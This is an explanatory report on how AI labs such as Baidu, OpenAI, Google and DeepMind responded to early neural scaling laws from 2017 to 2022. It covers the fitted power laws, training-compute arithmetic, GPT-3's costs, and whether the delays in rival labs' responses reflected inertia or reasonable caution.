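# How AI labs responded to early neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

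## What a scaling law says, and how to time a lab's response to one

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how far a neural network's error will fall as its developers enlarge it, train it on more data or use more computation in training. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, described such regularities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), from OpenAI, gave a fuller set for language models. OpenAI announced its very large model GPT-3 four months later. Most comparable models from other laboratories did not appear until 2021 or 2022.

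That gap bears on how well competition works between AI companies. If well-funded rivals ignored a published, easily checked way to build better models, they may be ignoring others, but the episode is much weaker evidence of this if they had good reasons to wait. To judge which happened, we need to know what the scaling laws predicted and to measure the delay in a way that doesn't depend on when a company chose to publicize its model.

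### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words; in the OpenAI team's 2020 dataset, a word came to about 1.4 tokens on average. The number of tokens a model trains on, D, measures its training data. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of its size. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to improve the predictions.

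The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a test text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, measured in nats. A perfect model would have a loss of zero. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats means about 14%.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues gave a simple way to estimate it. When the network reads one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass forward through the network costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations for each token, and over the whole of training:

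C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²¹, FLOP. A cluster that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 69 days to do it. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens would take the same compute, so anyone with a fixed compute budget has to choose how to divide it between model size and training data. Compute-optimal training uses the division that gives the lowest loss.

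The shortcut leaves out some smaller computations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP as the training compute for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The shortcut gives 5.0 × 10²³, about an eighth too low, which is close enough for comparing labs.

### Power laws and the floor beneath them

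In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by some other factor, wherever on the curve one begins. The simplest form for a language model is

L = (x₀ / x)^α

where L is the loss, x is the model size, the data or the compute, and x₀ is a constant fitted to the experiments. The exponent α sets the steepness. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α, which is why these results look so orderly in print.

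The exponents for language are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute figure assumes that the developer divides the compute well. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the compute multiplies it by 0.97. The table shows how much a resource must grow to cut the loss by a given amount at an exponent of 0.05 and, for comparison, at 0.5, which older theoretical work had predicted for growth in training data.

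| Cut in loss | Compute needed at α = 0.5 | Compute needed at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 20% | 1.6 times as much | 87 times as much |
| 50% | 4 times as much | about 1 million times as much |

Each further step also starts from a higher cost. Suppose a lab has spent $100,000 on a run. With the small exponent, a run that lowers the loss by 10% would cost about $820,000, and a run that lowers it by another 10% would cost about $6.8 million. A manager could read the same straight line as a guarantee of progress or as a very poor return on spending.

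The loss can't fall for ever, because language is partly unpredictable. After "the capital of France is" one continuation is nearly certain, but after "she walked into the" dozens are reasonable, and no model can know which one a writer picked. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore added a constant to the formula:

L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

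Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the entropy of the data, meaning its built-in unpredictability. The rest is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives the same floor in theoretical form, with the loss approaching the entropy rate of the text from above. Hoffmann and colleagues split the reducible part further, into one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows:

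L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor on the loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. Increasing N alone reduces only the middle term, so if a model has too little data, its loss stays well above E however large the model becomes.

A floor on the loss makes progress look slower still. If a model's loss is 3.0 nats and the floor is 1.5, doubling the compute at an exponent of 0.05 takes about 0.05 nats off the reducible half, so the total loss falls by less than 2%. Nobody in 2020 knew where the real floor was. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their language curves without a constant and saw no sign of levelling off, though they noted that the curves must eventually flatten. Later that year, Henighan and colleagues still could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language, even with data from the largest models.

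For a lab deciding whether to spend millions, the more important question is how much a few hundredths of a nat are worth. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, though they suspected that smooth gains in loss might hide abrupt gains in ability. Henighan and colleagues had some encouraging evidence. When they adapted their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the models' own loss had come close to its floor. A sceptic in 2020 could fairly have asked for the same result in language.

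There was also no theory explaining why the laws held. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without one it was hard to say when their laws could be trusted, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear. A straight line that has held over many orders of magnitude is good evidence that it will hold over the next one, but weaker evidence that it will hold over the next three.

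### Dense and sparse models

Parameter counts from 2020 to 2022 are a poor guide to which lab had trained the most powerful model, because some models were dense and others were sparse. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model, usually a mixture-of-experts, contains many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token.

The formula C ≈ 6ND holds for dense models. For a sparse model, N must count only the parameters used for each token. A hypothetical sparse model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, takes about as much compute per token to train as a dense model with 50 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues list two sparse Google models, Switch at 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM at 1.2 trillion, and point out that such models use relatively little compute for their size. The largest dense model in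 their comparison had 530 billion. Sparse models are engineering achievements and may be good value, but a lab that built one had not necessarily made the same bet as GPT-3, which was to use far more compute to train a single model.

For that reason, a fair comparison of labs has to go by compute. Ben Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, defines a "GPT-3-like" model as a dense network that learned to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute and enough data to approximately follow the known scaling laws. This report calls such a model GPT-3-class. The threshold is about a third of the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP estimated for GPT-3. Cottier concedes that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, since a lab can waste any amount of it.

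### Four dates

Timing a lab's response requires four dates: when a result becomes public, when the lab starts a training run in response, when that run ends, and when the lab announces the model. The training lag is the time from the result becoming public to the end of the run, and the publication lag is the time from the result becoming public to the announcement.

Suppose a result appears in January, and a lab starts its training run in October, finishes in December and announces the model the following November. The training lag is 11 months and the publication lag is 22. Someone who counted to the announcement would conclude that the lab took twice as long to respond as it did. The lab spent the second 11 months testing the model, writing it up and perhaps deliberately keeping quiet about it, so that delay was not caused by doubt about the result.

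The error can be large. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's project, dates Gopher to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021. Cottier estimates that the Gopher paper could have been ready nine months sooner and the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, so OpenAI's dates need the same care as other labs' dates.

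The start of the run would be the best date to use because it is closest to the decision, but labs seldom publish it. Even the start comes some time after the decision, because the lab first has to gather the text, reserve the chips and write software that splits one model across hundreds of them. The training lag is a compromise that includes both this preparation and the run itself, so it also somewhat overstates how long a lab took to decide.

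The choice of starting point and the definition of a response can each change the answer more than any of this. Gopher took seven months measured from GPT-3, eleven months from the OpenAI scaling paper, and about three years from the Baidu study. The right starting point depends on what one thinks each publication should have convinced a careful reader of. A project that was already under way when a result appeared isn't a response to it, although the result may have made the project bigger. A lab can also look idle while it is training models, because there is no date to measure to if it never announces a run that failed or that it preferred to keep secret.

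### Inertia and reasonable caution

A long training lag can result from inertia, reasonable caution or being unable to train the model. Inertia here means failing to act on evidence that the lab would have judged worth acting on if it had examined it. Reasonable caution means deciding to wait when the costs, risks and evidence of the time justified waiting, even if the decision later proved wrong. A group that lacked the money to train a model fits neither definition. Cottier found that access to compute was the main obstacle to building GPT-3-class models in general.

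The two explanations predict different behaviour, especially towards cheap tests. Scaling laws are unusual among research claims because someone who doubts them can check them at small scale. Hestness and colleagues trained models on subsets of a dataset, starting in some cases with a thousandth of it and roughly doubling the size each time, and read the trend from the results. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, fitted a formula to small combinations of model and data and used it to predict the error of larger ones. Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one part in 2,600 of the compute used for GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final GPT-3 run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. At the same price per operation, the small run would cost under $5,000 and a series of still smaller ones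 would add little, so the researchers' time would cost more than the compute.

So a cautious lab should have run tests like these before anything else. It should also have recorded its reasons at the time, such as in a paper or a budget decision that names a doubt, and acted when evidence on that doubt arrived. A lab held back by inertia would skip the tests, give its reasons only afterwards, if at all, and act when a rival was getting attention.

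A defender of the slower labs can fairly point out that small-scale tests have limits. Hestness and colleagues warned that badly tuned small models can do no better than guessing, even with an amount of data that should be enough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the lower-compute runs in their original data and used it to predict the higher-compute runs. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Small tests also measure loss, so they can confirm the trend without showing whether the large model will be useful. A lab could therefore run the tests, believe the trend and still decline to pay for a large model. On the caution account, though, it would have had to check the small-scale evidence before declining.

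Labs don't publish every experiment, and an internal memo explaining a decision to wait may never become public. Finding no tests and no stated reasons for waiting is therefore only moderate evidence of inertia.

The last prediction is hard to apply because GPT-3 brought evidence and publicity in the same week. Cottier concludes that a lack of insight into how useful such models were, and how predictable the benefits of scaling were, held back DeepMind and Google, which already had the engineers, data and computing power within reach. He also ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up other developers. Both findings are his inferences from case studies, and each could reflect either inertia or sensible caution. A lab could have checked the predictability of scaling for itself at small expense, so ignorance of it looks like inertia. The usefulness of a very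 large model was much harder to establish without building one, so a lab that waited for someone else to show it may have been sensible. The best evidence of how a lab responded to the scaling results is therefore what it did before May 2020, when they were public but the excitement over GPT-3 had not begun.

Both explanations can be true of one lab. A research team may run the small experiments and write up the case while the people who control the chips never read it. A lab may also pay no attention until a rival's success forces it to respond, train a competing model quickly, and then hold that model back for a year out of real concern about misuse. In that case, inertia lengthens the training lag, and caution lengthens the time between the end of the run and the announcement.

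## Baidu's 2017 study and the two years after it

In December 2017 Hestness and colleagues, a team of nine at Baidu's research arm, measured how much more data and larger models reduce error. Most people in the field already believed that both helped. The team considered the search for better network designs risky because it depended on flashes of insight. Increasing data and computation seemed safer to them, as long as someone could predict how much the results would improve. Their experiments used about 50 years of processing time in total, spread over many graphics processors (GPUs).

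### How the team measured a learning curve

The team chose four kinds of task: translating German into English, predicting the next word or character of English text, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and transcribing speech from nearly 12,000 hours of labelled audio. For each task they took a leading network design, trained versions of it on larger and larger random subsets of the data, and scored every version on the same held-out examples. They also removed regularisation (techniques that stop a network from memorising its training data) so that a network's size was the main limit on what it could learn.

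Baidu's researchers trained many small networks on the smallest subset of the data and kept the one with the lowest error. They used its size to choose which sizes to try on the next subset, and repeated this up to the largest. This gave them the lowest error for each subset and the number of parameters in the network that reached it.

The search over sizes mattered because a network of fixed size runs out of room. The error of such a network followed

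ε(m) = αm^β + γ

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, β is a negative exponent and γ is the error that remains once the network can absorb no more. This γ is a limit of the network, so a larger network lowers it, whereas the irreducible loss is a limit of the data. The limit was plain in speech recognition. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. When the team took the best network at each data size instead, the floor mostly disappeared and a longer stretch of power law remained.

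Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can only guess. Their image networks did no better than chance with fewer than about 25 photographs per category. In the second, the power-law region, each increase in data cuts the error by a predictable proportion. In the third, the curve flattens towards the irreducible error, which wrong labels can raise. The team saw this last region in toy problems but not in any of their real tasks.

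### The exponents, and what they cost

The exponents differed greatly between tasks. The last two columns of the table follow from them by arithmetic.

| Task | Exponent β | Data needed for 10% less error | Data needed for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (best guess) | −0.309 | 1.4 times as much | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 1.4 times as much | 10 times as much |
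| Translation | −0.128 | 2.3 times as much | 225 times as much |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 3.1 times as much | 1,600 times as much |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 4.9 times as much | 36,000 times as much |

Changing the network hardly affected these slopes. The team tested word prediction with two kinds of recurrent network, both of which read text one word at a time. One was the LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, and the other had a rather different design. Their curves had almost the same exponent. A better design or training method lowered the whole curve by a few per cent without changing its steepness. If that held generally, each new design would give a one-off reduction in error, and only more data and larger models would keep the error falling.

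The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, but more slowly. In word prediction, the number of parameters rose as the data to the power 0.69, so 100 times the data required about 24 times the parameters. In image classification the power was 0.57, so the same increase in data required about 14 times the parameters.

Word prediction shows what these numbers meant for a budget. If the data grow by a factor k, the error changes by a factor k^β. To halve the error at an exponent of −0.07, one needs

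k^(−0.07) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.07) ≈ 20,000

With the unrounded LSTM exponent, −0.066, halving the error would take about 36,000 times as much data, so a difference in the third decimal place nearly doubles the data required. The model would also need to be about 1,400 times larger. Since compute rises with parameters times data, training would take about 50 million times the compute.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that scaling was likely to improve accuracy predictably, which meant a lab could now get a better language model by spending more, without a new idea. But of all the tasks they studied, language improved the least with scale, and they noted that its small exponents meant current models would need significantly more data to get much better.

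### What the study left open

The team did not test the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published six months earlier. It processes the words of a passage in parallel and later became the basis of GPT-3. The finding that design hardly affects the slope suggested that Transformers would follow a similar curve, but confirming this required a direct test.

The Baidu team also did not fit a single law covering model size, data and compute together. They could say how large a network suited a given dataset, but they had no formula for deciding whether a lab with a fixed number of chips should use them to train a larger network or to train on more text.

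For speech and translation, the error directly measured the quality of a product. But in 2017 Hestness and colleagues described language models mainly as components that help speech recognisers and translators choose likely word sequences, and it is hard to justify spending a lot of money on a slightly better component. The team didn't test whether a lower loss would let a language model answer questions or write an essay, and few people at the time would have thought to ask.

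The straightness of the lines also depended partly on judgement. At about a tenth of the full dataset, the word models began to do worse than the trend predicted. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning, adjusted the batch sizes and learning rates, and closed much of the gap. They may well have been right, since large models are harder to train. But a researcher who blames every bad point on tuning will struggle to notice when a curve really is bending. The largest word models were trained on 40% of a dataset of roughly a billion words, so forecasting the performance of a model trained on hundreds of billions of words meant extending the line about a thousandfold.

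### Other evidence from the same years

Baidu's speech group had seen a similar pattern two years earlier. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a system for transcribing English and Mandarin and tested how its accuracy changed with the amount of training audio. The English system got 29.2% of words wrong with 120 hours of audio, 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. They reported a power law in which ten times the data cut errors by about 40%. Their results fit that only loosely, because the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%. One likely reason is that the network stayed at 68 million parameters, which would have left it less and less able to use the extra audio. In a separate test, errors kept falling as they enlarged the network to 100 million parameters.

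Google had comparable evidence for images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained networks on an internal collection of 300 million pictures, about 300 times as many as the usual research dataset. The networks improved even though a fifth of the labels were wrong, and after further training on specific tasks they set new records in object detection and human pose estimation. The larger networks gained most. An earlier study had found that object detection levelled off at 100 million images, but Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small to benefit from more.

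Sun and colleagues described the gains from more data as logarithmic. In a logarithmic law, each doubling of the data adds the same number of points to the score, while in a power law each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Over the thirtyfold range they tested, from 10 million to 300 million pictures, the two are hard to tell apart. According to the survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern in 2018 with pictures from Instagram. The wording may have made scaling sound less attractive. Sun and colleagues concluded that exponential increases in data still produced modest improvements, and their main detection score rose from 34.3 to 36.7 when they replaced the standard collection with the 300-million-picture one. Even so, they complained that the field put enormous effort into engineering and almost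 none into data.

The joint law for model size and data came from outside the large companies. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues, who worked mainly at universities, varied both at the same time on six image datasets and three text datasets. They found that the error was close to the sum of a term for data, a term for model size and a constant floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a similar sum in 2022. Rosenfeld and colleagues also added a correction for models so small that they perform no better than chance. In one test, they fitted the law to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error at full size with all the data. The predictions were off by less than 5% on average for photographs and for a 100-million-word text collection.

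One of the text models Rosenfeld and colleagues trained was a small Transformer with 41 million parameters, so by the end of 2019 there was published evidence that the pattern extended to the new design. They did not say how to divide a fixed compute budget, though a reader could have worked that out by combining their formula with the compute needed for training.

### Baidu's own projection

Three members of the 2017 team followed up with *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), which set a target for each task and used the fitted curves to work out what reaching it would take. For word prediction, the target was a loss of 2.48 nats per word, about a quarter below the best existing model's 3.37, and reaching it would require 100 times the data. They chose 2.48 because it was near older estimates of the entropy of English. Halving the loss would have meant going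 far below those estimates, so the factor of 36,000 was never a realistic requirement.

| Task | Growth in data | Growth in model | Projected parameters | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
| Image classification | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |
| Language modelling, by word | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | about 84 years |
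| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | about 44 years |
| Language modelling, by character | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | about 9,600 years |

The character model would have been nearly as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The paper also cited Google's stated aim of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words by combining many small networks. Researchers were therefore openly discussing very large language models before OpenAI built one.

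Their plan for the word model replaced the LSTM with a variant that needed less compute. It split each batch of text among 512 groups of four chips, and spread the network's layers over the four chips in each group because no single chip had enough memory. They estimated that 2,048 chips would finish one pass through 77 billion words in 7.2 days. At the speed they assumed, this would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used for GPT-3. It would also take about 350,000 chip-hours, which would cost $700,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour. The 2017 study had used more chip-hours, though on older chips.

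A large technology company could therefore have afforded the training run, but the plan depended on processing 65,536 text sequences at each step, which the researchers thought might become feasible with future techniques. The model was also recurrent, a design that is hard to run in parallel and that the Transformer was already replacing. Although they had measured the scaling curve and estimated the cost of the next point on it, the researchers did not propose training the model. They treated the result as a hardware problem and urged chip designers to add memory and larger caches.

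### Where the people went

Hestness and Diamos listed Baidu as their institution on the 2019 paper but gave personal email addresses, which suggests that the group was already breaking up. Author lists show where some of its members went. Sharan Narang, who had worked on both Deep Speech 2 and the 2017 study, co-wrote the 2019 paper on Google's language model T5. Three of the Deep Speech 2 team and one author of the 2017 study worked on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. Heewoo Jun, another author of the 2017 study, joined OpenAI and worked on its second scaling paper in 2020. Erich Elsen, from the speech team, co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 paper on compute-optimal training.

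The best-known alumnus is Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on scaling and later co-founded Anthropic. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Baidu had simply told him and his colleagues to build the best speech recogniser they could, with plenty of data and GPUs, whereas academic researchers must invent something clever and new. He added layers, trained for longer and used more data, and the results kept improving. At first he assumed that this pattern was limited to speech. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, persuaded him otherwise by saying that models "just want to learn", and over the next few years he saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota. He said GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, convinced him that the pattern also held for language, because a model trained only to predict text could learn many other tasks with a little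 further training.

Amodei gave these accounts after events had proved him right, and they differ in detail. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024 that he "didn't measure things precisely" at Baidu and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the pattern, although the Deep Speech 2 paper, which carries his name, does contain measurements. He told Fridman that he first saw the GPT-1 results in 2017, a year before OpenAI published them. In a later conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that he wrote down his view at about that time in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2, in 2019, gave him confidence. These accounts are compatible if his confidence grew in stages. In all of them, he attributes his belief to his own experiments and OpenAI's models, and he had left Baidu before the 2017 study appeared.

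He also told a16z that he had spent a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, between working at Baidu and OpenAI, so Google was exposed to the idea through him as well as through published work.

### Ignored, unknown or not yet actionable

The 2017 result was known, at least to others studying how error scales. The OpenAI team cited it in January 2020. Rosenfeld and colleagues called it the most relevant earlier work on data, but emphasised its "prohibitive computational costs", since the Baidu team had needed to search for the right network at every size. Rosenfeld's later thesis presented scaling laws chiefly as a remedy for the soaring cost of deep learning. Like the Baidu team, he treated the growth in cost as something to manage.

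Whether labs ignored the result or had good reason not to act on it depends on the year. In early 2018, reasonable caution explains their inaction well. The evidence for language came from recurrent networks, and more training data helped language modeling less than any other task in the study. Language models were also components in other products, and nobody had shown that a lower loss would be worth millions of dollars.

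GPT-1 in mid-2018 and GPT-2 in early 2019 weakened that case by giving people a reason to want a better language model for its own sake. Spending millions was still debatable, but it was much easier to justify spending thousands to repeat Baidu's word-prediction experiment with Transformers, which would have resolved the most obvious doubt about the 2017 result. Some labs may have done this privately. In published work, Rosenfeld and colleagues came close with their 41-million-parameter network, using far less computing power than Google had.

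## OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3

On 23 January 2020 OpenAI published the test that the Baidu study had not run. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes on English text and found that their losses also fell along power laws. The smallest network had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2, the company's best language model at the time. These counts exclude the parameters that store the vocabulary and word positions, because the trend was cleaner without them. The text came from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. It amounted to 23 billion tokens, and the team trained some models on as little as a thousandth of it.

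### The three laws and the advice that followed

Each law describes what happens when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful.

| Scarce resource | Fitted law for the loss, in nats | Range of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | eight orders of magnitude |

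A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The third law assumes that the developer divides the compute well and trains on batches of text small enough to waste no computation.

Kaplan and colleagues also settled some of the doubts left by the 2017 results. When they varied the depth and width of their networks but kept the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. LSTMs trained on the same text predicted the first words of a passage as well as the Transformers did but fell behind on later words, so the Transformers made better use of a long context. The Transformers' loss was a little higher on books and Wikipedia than on web pages, but it fell in parallel as the models grew.

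Kaplan and colleagues also found that as the compute budget (C) grows, the best model size rises as about C^0.73 and the amount of data as about C^0.27. A lab with 100 times the compute should therefore train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text, because large models learn more from each token than small ones. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling, but Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it took less compute to train a bigger model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above its eventual value. Compared with stopping at 2% above, this required a model 2.7 times as large but used 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

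The Baidu team's earlier findings gave reason to doubt this. Their word-prediction results implied that a model eight times as large would need about 20 times the data, while Kaplan and colleagues thought five times would be enough to avoid overfitting (memorising the training text instead of learning from it). Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the disagreement but didn't explain it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the OpenAI advice gave data too small a share.

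The model size only had to be approximately right. By the same calculations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need no more than 20% extra compute.

### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their laws could not all hold for ever. Their compute law predicts that the loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute. But a developer who follows their advice increases the amount of text only slowly as compute grows, and the data law limits how low the loss can go with that much text. This limit falls as roughly C^−0.03. The predicted loss falls faster, so it must eventually drop below the limit, and at that point the two laws contradict each other.

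"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the point where its two loss trends cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a model of about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens of text and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, according to the paper. Recalculating with the paper's rounded constants gives a crossing nearer 10⁵ petaflop/s-days, because the trend lines are so shallow that a tiny change in either exponent moves the crossing a long way.

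The crossing implied that at least one of the laws would fail at or before that point. Kaplan and colleagues also speculated that it might mark where a Transformer had extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used about a third of the compute predicted for it.

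### GPT-3 and what it cost

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) presented GPT-3, a dense Transformer with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model. Its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Training it on 300 billion tokens, mostly filtered web text, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (3,640 petaflop/s-days). OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens to see which abilities grew with size.

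| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | 355 million | 250 billion | 6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | 355 million | 2 trillion | 49 |
| T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 382 |
| GPT-3 13B | OpenAI | 13 billion | 300 billion | 268 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 |

These are Brown and colleagues' own estimates. They show how far OpenAI had followed its own advice, since Google's T5 processed more than three times as many tokens as GPT-3 with about a tenth of the compute. Yet GPT-3 didn't follow the formula exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the constants from January give a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters trained on only 100 to 150 billion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a later forecasting post, applied those laws and called 300 billion tokens "inefficiently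 much data" for the GPT-3 family.

Brown and colleagues gave no price, so outsiders have worked it out from the compute. Suppose that each chip sustained 28 trillion operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour. Training would then have taken

3.14 × 10²³ / 2.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds

of chip time. That is 3.1 million chip-hours, or $4.7 million. The independent writer Gwern, in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, put the figure at about $5 million, while Cottier's central estimate is $12 million. The answer depends mainly on how busy the chips were and what OpenAI paid for them. None of these figures includes salaries or failed runs, and the seven smaller models add another 14% to the compute.

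Training GPT-3 was expensive even for OpenAI. The team found too late that a programming error had left parts of some test sets in the training text. Brown and colleagues wrote that the cost of training made it infeasible to retrain the model, so they tried to measure how much the overlap had affected the results, and dropped several tests from the paper.

### What the fit predicts

The main scientific result was that the loss kept falling as the earlier laws had forecast. Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for all their models and drew a line along the lower edge of the curves, where each amount of compute had bought the lowest loss:

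L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives 1.73 nats. The January compute law gives 1.76 for the same budget, although it came from different text and from models less than a hundredth of the size. Brown and colleagues reported that the trend had continued for two more orders of magnitude, and conceded that one could perhaps detect a slight bend.

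Suppose a lab now spends 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 took. The predicted loss changes by a factor of

100^−0.048 ≈ 0.80

so it falls by about 20%, from 1.73 to 1.39 nats. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 18% to 25%. At the price per operation implied by Cottier's estimate, the run would cost $1.2 billion. It would also lie well beyond the point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail, even allowing for their factor of ten.

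The formula doesn't show whether 0.34 nats would be worth $1.2 billion, because that depends on what the better predictions let the model do. Tests of GPT-3 provided the evidence on this that Kaplan and colleagues had lacked. Brown and colleagues tested the model without further training. They described a task in words, or put some worked examples (usually 10 to 100) before a new question, and let the model continue the text. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and it rose faster when the model was given examples.

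The gains were uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 71% after seeing examples, ahead of the best specialised system at 68%. It scored 30% on Natural Questions, where the best specialised system scored 45%. It did little better than guessing when judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Lower loss brought useful abilities, but nobody could predict from the loss which abilities would come next. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to forecast benchmark scores by plotting them against loss and then using the January laws to project future loss, so its forecasts relied on both trends continuing.

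By the end of May 2020, GPT-3 had also made one published argument against scaling look much weaker. The argument relied on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Other researchers had noted that roughly doubling the size of the largest models had raised the best score by only 1.5%, and argued that further growth in hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples of the task, and to 86% with them.

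In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues, many of them from the same OpenAI group, extended the laws to images, video, mathematics and pairs of images and captions. The same kind of curve fitted each domain, and the best model size grew with compute at a similar rate. These results made it much less likely that the pattern was peculiar to English web text.

### Why OpenAI went first

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Without training for any particular task, it scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions in conversation and answered 4% of Natural Questions correctly. Both results were poor compared with those of specialised systems, but it was not obvious that a model trained only to predict text would score anything at all. OpenAI's researchers took the results as a reason to build a larger model. GPT-3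 later scored 82 out of 100 and 15% on the same two tests without examples in its prompt.

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. If that continued, frontier research would soon cost more than a nonprofit could easily raise. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take money from investors and cap their returns. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars, much of it on computing. Microsoft invested that summer and later supplied the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

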